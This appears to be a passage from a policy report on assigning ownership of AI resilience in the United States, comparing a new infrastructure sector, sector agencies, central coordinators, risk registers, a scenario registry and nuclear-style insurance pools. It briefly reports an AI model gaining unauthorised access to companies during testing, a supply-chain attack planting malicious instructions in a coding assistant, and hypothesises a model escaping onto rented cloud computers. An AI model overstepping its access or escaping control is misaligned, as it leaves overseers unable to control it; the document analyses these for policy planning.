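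The American order provided no new money. It told the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could fund people developing AI tools for finding flaws. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service, which also found it unclear who would pay for the extra help to states and local authorities. In August 2026, California announced its own AI Cyber Defense Program to find flaws and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure.

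The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made by far the largest pledge. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", several thousand times the size of the British scheme, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on several programmes, including resilience, diseases, jobs and communities. It did not specify in either announcement how much of the $25 billion would go to resilience.

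A company that adds to a danger should help pay for protection against it, as Miller's account of responsibility implies. But the foundation chooses what to fund, and it may find it easier to fund vaccine research than an investigation into how OpenAI's customers came to depend on its models. The foundation answers to its board, most of whose members have also sat on the company's board, and to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general can check that it keeps to its charitable purpose, but they don't decide which hospital needs a backup.

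Its wealth is also largely a stake in OpenAI, equal to about a quarter of the company when it made the pledge. A serious accident with one of OpenAI's models could therefore shrink the largest private fund for AI resilience just as people began to need it.

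## What happens if an agency or department is put in charge of AI resilience?

A public agency, unlike a company's foundation, has to answer to elected politicians for work it neglects, which is a good reason to give it the job of AI resilience. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ over who should be in charge. Some would make AI a new infrastructure sector with its own lead agency. Others would build on the agencies that already look after water, banks and hospitals, or would give the job to someone at the centre of government. A government could also list the risks from AI and name an owner for each, as Britain does for pandemics and power cuts.

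### Should AI be the seventeenth sector?

*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the fullest case for a new sector. It calls on the president to add AI to the 16 existing sectors through a new national security memorandum. The sector would include the companies that develop AI models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

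CISA has proposed four tests for deciding whether something should be a sector.

| CISA's test | The group's argument | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Do the members provide a common function? | They all develop, train, deploy or run AI systems | Fairly well, though a chip factory and a chatbot company have little else in common |
| Would disruption do debilitating harm? | Many services depend on a handful of models, so one fault can spread widely | Plausibly, but much of the evidence shows use and not dependence |
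| Do existing rules fail to manage the risks? | No authority covers dangers such as poisoned training data or stolen models on the scale needed | Well, at least for federal law |
| Would coordination help? | Each company protects itself and stops there | Well, since Kunreuther and Heal's model predicts the same |

A near miss at Amazon is more worrying evidence on disruption than how often federal employees use AI. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's AI coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, but an official who drafts emails with a chatbot can write them without one.

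Space and the bioeconomy, meaning industries based on biology, were earlier candidates for new sectors, but President Biden added neither when he renewed the list in 2024. Officials said that space systems were already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, while AI has none equal to its risks, and that AI faces dangers other industries don't. This reply answers the bioeconomy comparison well but is less convincing about space, because AI is at least as deeply embedded in other sectors as satellites are, and the group's own case depends on that.

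Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would bring some practical benefits. A lead agency would work with the industry on security standards and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would study threats to the industry and share what they could. The National Risk Management Plan, which goes to the president every two years, would have to cover AI. Developers would also have to report serious cyberattacks, though CISA has repeatedly delayed the rule that would require this. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, companies in a designated sector can get federal help responding to incidents and up-to-date intelligence on threats, often for free.

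#### Why CISA, and why not?

Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense as the lead because it already runs eight sectors and can coordinate across all departments. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war. He said the attempt to create a space sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because everyone in government had to agree on the lead agency.

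The turf war over AI had arguably already begun. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent clashed with a senior White House cyber official over how quickly to respond to Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent was also the one who heard Amazon's concerns about safety at Anthropic, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. Still, a turf war is a poor reason to leave the job unassigned, because assigning it would at least let departments have the argument before an emergency, when there is time for it.

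A more serious objection is that an AI sector would overlap with the information technology sector, which CISA already leads. Hayden says the new ANCHOR-CI arrangements let CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If so, CISA could bring in OpenAI or Anthropic without a presidential memorandum. A separate sector might still pay more attention to poisoned data and stolen models than a council full of ordinary software firms would. But Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management centre, warned against simply adding a sector and telling it to work like the other 16, because those are "all over the place".

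CISA would also be short of staff and money for the job. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) explains that the agency would normally lead work on how a model like Mythos could help infrastructure operators defend themselves, but that the administration had cut its funding and staff. Gooding's *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (2026) reports that in November a senator put the losses at 1,000 people and $385 million. She asked Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run the agency, whether he supported the cuts, and he declined to comment from outside it. CISA has started hiring again, but its acting chief wants people who "can pivot from day to day", according to Geller's *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (2026). That is sensible for a small agency,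 but it means a new AI sector might not get many specialists of its own.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's partial answer is that Congress should let the executive branch set minimum security standards. Congress could also have CISA audit data centres and work out enforceable rules with the companies. That would give CISA more power over AI companies than it has over most other private operators. But the president can't grant this power by memorandum, and without it CISA would only advise AI companies, as it does companies in other sectors.

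The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes more narrowly that only AI data centres become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. They now fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. The danger is real, since Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The think tank also wants more money and staff for CISA, and estimates that data centres need at least $2 billion of extra spending on physical and cyber defences by 2030. Data centres are much easier to define than the AI industry, but guarding them would not stop a poisoned model from running inside.

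#### Protecting AI or protecting people from it

Both proposals are mainly about protecting the AI industry. This overlaps with protecting society from AI, but the two are different jobs.

Suppose saboteurs damage a substation, cutting power to a data centre and shutting down a hospital's AI system. A lead agency for AI could have made the sabotage harder and could help the data centre reopen sooner, but it would have no particular reason to check whether the nurses could manage in the meantime. Every company in the AI sector may be working as intended when criminals use a model to clone a grandson's voice and empty a pensioner's bank account, or when hospital staff gradually forget how to work without their software. Americans for Responsible Innovation recognises this last danger, citing a review of 74 studies that found that human oversight gets worse once an automated system has offered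 an answer. But most of its recommendations concern the security of the industry.

An AI sector would therefore help society resist attacks that come through AI companies, such as the one on Amazon's coding assistant, and help those companies recover. This is useful because so many services rely on the same few models. But it would leave out most of the work of absorbing a shock, which happens in places like hospitals and pumping stations.

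### Leaving AI to the agencies that know each industry

Each existing lead agency could instead take responsibility for AI in its own field. The EPA would find out which water companies let AI agents run their pumps and whether staff could still run the pumps by hand. The health department would do the same for hospitals.

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) give some good reasons to organise the work this way. They point out that an AI failure at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while one at a utility might cut off the water. Somebody who knows the industry is more likely to notice which failures matter. They also compare AI with the internet, noting that utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. With AI, they think there is still a short time to add safeguards before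 changing course becomes too expensive and the workers who could have stepped in have gone. An agency that already deals with water companies could raise the need for safeguards while the companies are still choosing what to buy.

OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. After four roundtables with nearly 70 people from industry and government, the coalition made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, the use of AI for defence, and resilience after something has gone wrong. The coalition represents companies that sell security for operational technology, so it has an interest in more spending on it. But its main argument, that keeping equipment running should be a central aim of AI security policy, addresses the gap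 that an AI sector would leave.

The federal government has already tried a weak version of this design. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, President Biden's 2023 AI order required the lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. GAO found all of the assessments incomplete, and the work has since stalled. The agencies had to write assessments but received no new power to make a water company act on one. Their experience is stronger evidence against assigning duties without powers or money than about whether sector agencies are the right owners.

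Few people also understand both AI and a sector such as wastewater. Nine departments and agencies lead or help to lead the 16 sectors, and they would all compete for the same few experts. One solution is to keep the AI experts in one place and lend them out. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's centre of technical expertise on AI. The EPA could then ask CAISI how an AI agent is likely to fail and work out itself how that failure would affect a town's water.

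#### Harms that cross sectors

Sector agencies are worst at noticing a problem that is small in each sector but large overall. Suppose a faulty update to a popular model causes strange errors in five sectors. Each lead agency hears of four cases in a morning and would investigate if it heard of at least ten, so nobody investigates even though there are 20 cases in all.

The sectors also depend on each other. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI helps manage the power grid, while the data centres that run AI need power, water and telecommunications. After a blackout, the AI tool a grid operator uses to restore power could be in a data centre without power. The American Security Project adds that the largest data centres use up to five million gallons of water a day, yet no federal body covers the connection between water systems and information technology.

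The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* is a project to work out which essential functions matter most, how the failure of one spreads to others, and how well prepared each sector is. But someone still has to act on the results. If a hospital's weak point is the local water company, the health department can't order the company to fix it, and the EPA may have other priorities. So this design needs somebody above the sector agencies who can collect reports from all of them and settle disputes about who pays.

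### Someone at the centre

Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers work at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies cyber threats to infrastructure. They wrote *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* in September 2026, a week after Google disclosed that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three real companies during testing. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) observe that warnings achieve little "unless someone has the authority, resources and responsibility to act". Someone with all three would nearly meet the definition of an owner, which also requires a forum.

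They propose an "AI Assurance Compact" between developers, government and infrastructure operators, based on three principles. "Capability" means the United States stays ahead in AI. "Control" means constant testing and clear accountability. "Continuity" means essential services can keep running and recover when AI fails, or when someone tampers with it or has to disconnect it.

Some of the details are demanding:

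- Independent evaluators would work inside the leading developers, with much the same access as employees.
- A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going ahead with a high-risk activity. Designated authorities could order it to stop if they were not.
- Companies would have to report serious incidents quickly to the government and also to the organisations affected.

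The last of these would fill the gap that the state reporting laws leave for hospitals and other users.

Cilluffo and Sellers think who leads matters less than the mission, and that an AI "czar", a new force, existing agencies or some combination could do it. They have a point, because a new office without clear powers wouldn't achieve much. The Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced eleven days later, may prove to be an example. But the mission can't be separated for long from the question of who leads. If the compact were an agreement that companies could leave, the first developer that an authority told to stop might leave it. Enforceable checkpoints need a law that specifies who enforces them.

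Control of AI models and continuity of the services that use them also need to be close together. Suppose the authority discovers a dangerous fault in a model that half the country's hospitals are using to sort patients. If the hospitals have practised working without the model, the authority can order the developer to switch it off. If they haven't, the authority may have to leave it running, and the developer will know that. Preparing hospitals therefore makes the power to stop a model more credible. Whoever holds that power should at least be able to require the preparation, though giving one office both jobs has its own dangers.

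Egan and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security in November 2025, had been more specific about which agencies should do what. Under their proposal, CAISI would provide expertise and lead the government's work on AI risks. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group on AI and national security, which would report regularly to Congress. CISA would update its incident response instructions with help from AI companies. The government would also write contingency plans, hold exercises, and set up a process for reviewing each incident, which would make someone responsible for finding out why a system had failed.

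The reports to Congress are a strength because they create a forum. But four bodies would have some claim to lead, and a hospital manager who needed help might not know which to call. Egan and colleagues could answer that understanding a model and directing an emergency are different skills, and that good contingency plans would say who leads at each stage. That works if the plans exist before the emergency. The administration has so far taken a different approach. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the June 2026 order made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up the classified tests of AI models, and it wants Congress to establish a clear structure of leadership and accountability.

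A coordinator close to the president can settle disputes that CISA can't, but may be very busy. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. President Clinton's infrastructure coordinator also had too many other jobs. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators, whom any central office has to reach.

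### A name beside each risk

With a risk register, the government instead starts by listing what could go wrong, then names one owner for each risk. Britain already has most of what this requires but has yet to use it for AI. In the United States, the National Risk Management Plan could serve the same purpose.

This sample entry is for an imaginary country with 200 hospitals, and the figures are invented.

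| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hospitals lose an AI system they rely on for up to a week, for any reason |
| Owner | The emergency-planning unit in the health ministry |
| Budget | £6 million a year: £4 million for a yearly drill at each hospital, at £20,000 a drill, and £2 million for 25 staff |
| Trigger for extra preparation | More than 40 hospitals use the same model in urgent care |
| Trigger for taking charge | Ten hospitals lose the same system for more than four hours |
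| Reviewer | The national audit office, which visits 20 hospitals a year without warning and reports to parliament |

Of the two triggers, the one for preparation gives the unit work to do in the years before an emergency, unlike the thresholds in Britain's plans for catastrophic risks. To apply it, the unit must also find out which models hospitals use.

The reviewer has to be someone other than the owner. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the June order for letting the same officials set the standard for AI models and judge whether a model meets it, because no outsider can then catch their mistakes. It recommends having independent research centres assess the models instead. In the hospital case, checking needn't take many visits. If a tenth of the hospitals were only pretending to hold their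 drills, 20 random visits would have almost a nine in ten chance of finding at least one of them.

The entry gives the unit a duty, money and a forum, but no authority. It needs another line authorizing the unit to order any hospital to hold a drill and any supplier to explain how its product fails. If no law allows this, the government has to change the law or admit that the unit is the owner in name only.

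A risk register may prepare a country only for the risks it lists, as Britain's did before Covid. Describing risks by their effects helps a good deal. "Hospitals lose an AI system for a week" covers a cyberattack, a bad update, a bankrupt supplier and an order to switch off a dangerous model, and the drill is much the same for each. The register would still miss effects that nobody had imagined, so someone outside the government should have the job of suggesting additions.

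Registers also grow, as the American database of important assets did. As the Institute for Security and Technology puts it, "When everything is critical, nothing is critical." A first AI register should probably have ten or fifteen entries, each with enough funding to make a difference.

Hargreaves's warning about passing responsibilities to a new body applies here too, since hospitals might decide that the ministry's unit now looks after their backups. The entry can reduce this risk by listing what stays with the hospitals, such as keeping paper forms and training new staff to use them. Each hospital would still have to cope, and the unit would be responsible for making sure that all 200 can.

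### How the designs compare

| Design | Duty | Authority | Money | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sector led by CISA | To protect the AI industry | Little, unless Congress adds it | Uncertain after recent cuts | Congress, with GAO's help |
| Sector agencies, each for its own field | Clear within a sector, unclear between sectors | Depends on each sector's other laws | None extra unless Congress provides it | Congress, with GAO's help |
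| Central coordinator | As wide as its charter | The president's backing, or a law for enforceable checkpoints | Depends on the charter or law | The president, and Congress if it must report there |
| Risk register | Clear for each risk listed | Only if each entry comes with legal powers | In each entry, if the finance ministry agrees | The named reviewer and the legislature |

No design automatically supplies all four parts. In the American cases, the missing parts are usually authority and money, which only Congress can provide in full. The designs are also more compatible than their supporters' disagreements suggest. Sector agencies are the natural owners of most entries on a register, because most of the work happens in their industries. CISA could own the entry for attacks on AI companies without needing a new sector.

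Other entries would have no natural owner. In Mengesha and colleagues' scenario of a runaway model, the owner would need to find the machines the model was using and get several companies to switch them off within hours. A sector agency couldn't do that, so a central coordinator would have to take the entry or assign it to someone with the legal power to order the shutdown. Someone would also have to stop departments from refusing risks they didn't want. The register therefore needs a person in charge whom ministers or cabinet secretaries can't ignore, though that person can delegate most of the work.

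## Can ownership be shared out without a lead agency?

Even a good risk register assigns each task to a single body, which somebody in government has to choose. The alternative is to leave the work with the many organisations that already do parts of it, but define each one's share clearly enough to check. Mengesha's paper on coordination proposes a public register of promises for this. American nuclear operators have inspected one another since soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In theory, liability law can work without a plan, because it makes whoever causes the damage pay for it.

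### A register of promises

Mengesha calls the proposal a Scenario Response Registry. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel of technical experts, with rotating membership, sets a library of scenarios in which AI does serious harm.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file plans for these scenarios. Each plan states what would make the organisation act, what it would do, and what staff or money it has set aside.
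3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and overlaps.
4. The participants hold drills, and the results feed into the next version of the scenarios.

Leading developers' safety policies already include triggers, but the policies mainly govern what a company does with its own models. They don't cover what a cloud company should expect once a model has escaped.

Suppose that, in a scenario close to one of Mengesha's, a model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers but has failed to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. A cloud company might file this plan, whose details are invented.

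| Part of the plan | What the cloud company promises |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A federal agency asks in writing for the suspension of an account that may be running an escaped model |
| Action | Suspend the account within two hours and save its data for investigators |
| Resources | A team on call day and night, at $3 million a year |
| Bond | $5 million, which the company loses if the trigger occurs and it does nothing |

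The model's developer promises to tell CISA within 24 hours of noticing that the model has escaped, and CISA promises to hold a conference call with the big cloud companies. Each plan is sensible, but together they leave the model running, because the cloud company is waiting for a written request that no agency has promised to send.

The registrar can spot this from a desk, before any emergency. It might also notice that the developer and the cloud company both plan to hire the same investigators, who have only one team. Even if CISA adds the missing letter to its plan and sends it at once, the model could still run for 26 hours after the developer notices the escape. Then a drill shows that the cloud company needs nine hours instead of two, because the account uses machines in three countries. The company corrects its plan, and the panel adds a scenario in which one of those countries refuses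 to help.

#### Would anyone keep the promises?

Mengesha would back the promises with bonds or insurance that a company forfeits if it fails to act. Companies with good plans could also get lighter regulation, access to public computing, or a better chance at government contracts.

A bond works only if losing it costs more than keeping the promise. If suspending the account would cost the cloud company $8 million in lost business and refunds, it would rather forfeit the $5 million. If the chance of proving that the trigger had occurred were only 50%, the bond would have to exceed $16 million. A written request is easy to prove, but companies that write their own triggers have a reason to choose vague ones that are harder to prove, such as "if we judge the risk to be serious." Someone would therefore have to grade the plans as well as collect them.

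Secrecy is a harder problem. A list of how long each cloud company takes to react would be very useful to an attacker, so Mengesha would publish the scenarios widely but show the plans only to the registrar and "relevant actors". But the scheme helps people coordinate only if they know what others will do. A hospital whose software runs on the suspended account needs to know it may lose it within two hours. If hundreds of hospitals can read the plan, it won't stay secret for long. The registrar could perhaps send each hospital only the part that affects it.

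Mengesha acknowledges other ways the registry could fail. Organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or treat filing as a substitute for preparing. Companies could press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, and officials could press it to add ones that enlarge their own powers. The library could also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues cite the US National Planning Scenarios, a fixed set from the mid-2000s that kept shaping a list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

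Mengesha argues that an imperfect registry soon is better than a perfect one later, and that a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. This is a persuasive argument for starting with a basic version. But the organisations least willing to take part may well be the least prepared, so a voluntary registry would probably miss some of the worst gaps, and only a law could make those organisations file.

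The scheme also needs an owner for the registry itself. That is a much smaller job than running a lead agency, because the registrar doesn't need to know how to carry out the tasks in it. The registrar can find that no agency has promised to do a task, but Mengesha gives it no power to make one do it. Mengesha and colleagues' later paper on crisis planning recommends that governments choose a lead institution in advance for each type of crisis, which suggests that the registry would work better alongside named owners than in place of them.

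### How nuclear operators came to police one another

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than a hundred interviews, describes how poor safety practices were before the accident and how INPO helped to change them. The companies were "hostages" because another accident at any one plant could turn the public and the regulators against all of them.

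Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. The settlement protected the industry's reputation but kept the public from learning more about what had gone wrong.

INPO inspects plants, collects good practices, and gives each operator a report card with recommendations. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but insurance makes it hard for an operator to ignore. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site to pay for cleanup after an accident. Only one insurer provides it, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned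 by its policyholders. NEIL insures only members of INPO, and INPO's inspections affect the premiums. So an operator that left INPO would lose the insurance that federal rules require.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also revoke a plant's licence. INPO once gave the commission damaging information about a plant owner, whose chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. Trout reports other scholars' view that the industry keeps regulating itself partly because it fears more government regulation if it stops.

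No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. The country's reactors produced a little over half of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90% in most years since the early 2000s, which suggests that they break down less. But federal rules also became stricter after the accident, and owners found more profitable ways to run their plants, so we can't tell from these figures how much INPO contributed. INPO and federal inspectors also failed for years to notice that acid was eating into the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found a deep hole in 2002.

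#### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026) that the largest AI companies are in the same position and could follow the same blueprint. Trout also expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry, and adds that developers would need to oversee one another even if they all had good intentions. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A review by a rival could catch some of these errors.

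Most of the other conditions that helped INPO are missing.

| Condition | US nuclear operators after 1979 | US AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts them all | Yes | Probably |
| They compete for the same customers | Hardly, since most had local monopolies | Fiercely |
| Inspectors from rivals could learn valuable secrets | Seldom | Often |
| A regulator can withdraw their licence | Yes | No, since there are no licences |
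| They need insurance from a shared insurer | Yes | No |

Competition is probably the most important difference. An electricity company in Ohio gained nothing by hiding a better way to maintain valves from a company in Georgia, but an AI developer that lets a rival's staff test its unreleased model may be showing them its next product.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to share ownership without a lead agency by creating a standards body. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the collaboration in September. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) says they hope to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, Li Jia reports for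 the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. A careless company outside the group could still ruin the members' reputation.

The model for this authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan reports that a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. The new body's enforcement powers are still unclear.

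*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI, rates self-regulation as the weakest of four approaches because nobody independent checks the companies' claims. That rating does not cover industry schemes with independent auditors, so the planned authority could do better if its auditors can publish unfavorable findings. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, in which they promised to accept independent audits. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The nuclear precedent supports this, since INPO had both a compulsory insurance requirement and a regulator to call on.

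Even a strong authority might do little for hospitals and waterworks. INPO could improve reactor safety because its members ran the reactors, but AI developers don't run the organizations that have to cope when a model fails.

### The antitrust obstacle

Mutual oversight requires competitors to talk to one another, and American antitrust law makes some of those conversations risky. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together and wrote that this would need an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their claim of an illegal agreement on the companies' public statements. Whether or not the plaintiffs win, company lawyers now have a reason to advise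 executives to say less about safety.

An antitrust waiver looks unlikely for now. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree limits among themselves. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep rivals out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. These suspicions are reasonable, because an agreement to release new models more slowly could benefit whoever is already ahead.

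Still, the companies may need less protection than they have asked for. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that several existing routes leave room for joint safety work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law permits such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes a narrower proposal in Congress, a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of information about threats.

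The narrower approach fits resilience well. A joint drill or a common form for reporting accidents doesn't limit what anyone sells, while an agreement to delay new models does. Mengesha's registry could involve both kinds of cooperation. A developer that promises to warn cloud companies about an escaped model takes fairly little legal risk, but one that promises to postpone its next release if its rivals do the same may be making the kind of agreement that the consumers allege. Filing plans with a public registrar, who passes on only what others need, would reduce the risk but would not by itself make the companies immune.

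### Making someone pay

Liability could lead developers to take some precautions without any meetings between competitors. Suppose an AI accident would cost the public $100 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If a safety measure costing $40 million a year would halve that chance, a developer that had to pay for all the damage would adopt it, because it would save $50 million a year in expected damages.

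If the developer has only $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, so halving the risk saves it $10 million and the measure is no longer worth buying. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The measure also isn't worth buying for a richer developer if courts can trace only one in five such accidents to their source, because its expected saving is again $10 million.

Insurance can help with smaller losses. It weakens a company's incentive to be careful, since someone else pays, but insurers can restore that incentive by inspecting the companies they cover, charging careless ones more, or refusing to cover them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that insurers do this best when they specialise and cover a few large customers against catastrophes. But some insurers have found it easier to help customers avoid lawsuits, for instance by burying damaging information, than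 to help them avoid accidents.

Ordinary insurance cannot cover the largest losses. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. In the example, an insurer that had to pay only the first $20 billion of losses would have no more reason than the poorer developer to insist on the safety measure.

#### The nuclear insurance pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 raises more money from the nuclear industry by making operators share the cost of one another's accidents.

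| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Second | Every operator, after the accident | Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | Every operator, if a court finds that the bill may exceed both layers | Up to about $7.9 million a reactor, or $750 million in all |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

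If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the first layer would pay $500 million. The other $4.5 billion would come to about $47 million for each reactor, including reactors thousands of miles away. The act also caps what operators owe, so anything above roughly $16 billion is no longer their problem. (The Japanese government expects the Fukushima accident of 2011 to cost several times that much, including work at the plant itself.)

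The system quickly helped victims of Three Mile Island. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend, which some did. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

The pool was less effective at preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1975 Congress made operators share large losses, but Trout points out that they set up neither NEIL nor an effective body to police themselves until after the accident. A possible future bill was apparently too remote to make them inspect one another's plants. The accident changed their minds, and the premiums they then paid to NEIL in advance gave them a continuing reason to care about one another's safety.

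#### Could AI have a pool of its own?

By late 2025, specialist insurers such as Armilla and large ones such as Munich Re were selling cover for small and medium-sized failures of AI products, while other insurers were excluding AI from their general policies. Trout reports that ordinary policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy has little insurance against an AI catastrophe.

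Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry catastrophe insurance, ideally through a mutual like the nuclear industry's NEIL. The mutual could inspect its members, pay for safety research that no one company would fund alone, and give competitors a lawful place to discuss safety. Trout had already recommended that governments encourage such mutuals in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Another 2025 proposal, by Benjamin Gil Friedman, would make leading AI companies share any damages left unpaid after a disaster. Trout doubts that this would be enough, because nuclear operators had much the same arrangement before Three Mile Island.

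An AI pool would have fewer members to share the losses than the nuclear one. To match the second nuclear layer, five developers would each have to promise $3 billion, and they might have to pay it just as the accident was driving away customers. Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price for disasters that have never happened, though Trout replies that it is unclear which institution would do better.

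For resilience, who pays matters more than the size of the pool. Trout favours making developers alone liable for a narrow range of catastrophes, regardless of fault, which would save courts from tracing blame through a long supply chain. But a water company would then have less reason to keep its manual controls, because it would pay nothing for the damage to others if it had scrapped them. A better rule might let the pool pay victims first and then recover part of the money from any operator that had failed to take basic precautions.

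### What each design supplies

| Design | Duty | Authority | Money | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario Response Registry | Whatever each participant promises | Each participant's own, unless a law adds more | What each sets aside, and its bond | The registrar |
| INPO, with NEIL | To improve safety at members' plants | Peer pressure, backed by compulsory insurance | Members' fees and premiums | Its members, with a federal regulator watching |
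| Planned AI standards authority | To set standards for developers | Unclear | Probably its members' | Its members |
| Liability alone | To take reasonable care | Courts, after the harm | The defendant's, until it runs out | Courts |
| Price-Anderson pool | To pay victims | Federal law | Up to about $16 billion | The regulator and the courts |

INPO comes closest to shared ownership, but its "self-regulation" still depends on government. A federal rule requires nuclear operators to buy insurance, the insurer requires them to join INPO, and INPO inspects them. Congress could set up a similar system for AI by requiring insurance from any developer that sells models for use in critical infrastructure. The insurer could then refuse to cover a developer that had not filed its plans with the registry and tested them in a drill.

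That would give the registry some force without a lead agency to run it day to day, but it would reach only the companies that need the insurance. To get hospitals and water companies to practise working without AI, the government would have to bring them into the scheme too, and help the poorer ones pay for the drills.

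## Can an owner be named without concentrating power?

Making hospitals and water companies join such a scheme would give somebody power over thousands of organisations that have mostly run their own affairs. Many people understand why a task needs an owner but still dislike the idea of a resilience office that inspects, fines and overrules everyone else. How much they should worry depends on what the office is allowed to do.

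### Five powers an owner might hold

The authority that an owner needs is really a bundle of separate powers, and a legislature can grant them one at a time.

| Power | What the owner may do | Main danger | A task that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see information | Make hospitals report which AI models they use | Thieves or officials misuse a list of weaknesses | Finding out how many hospitals depend on one model |
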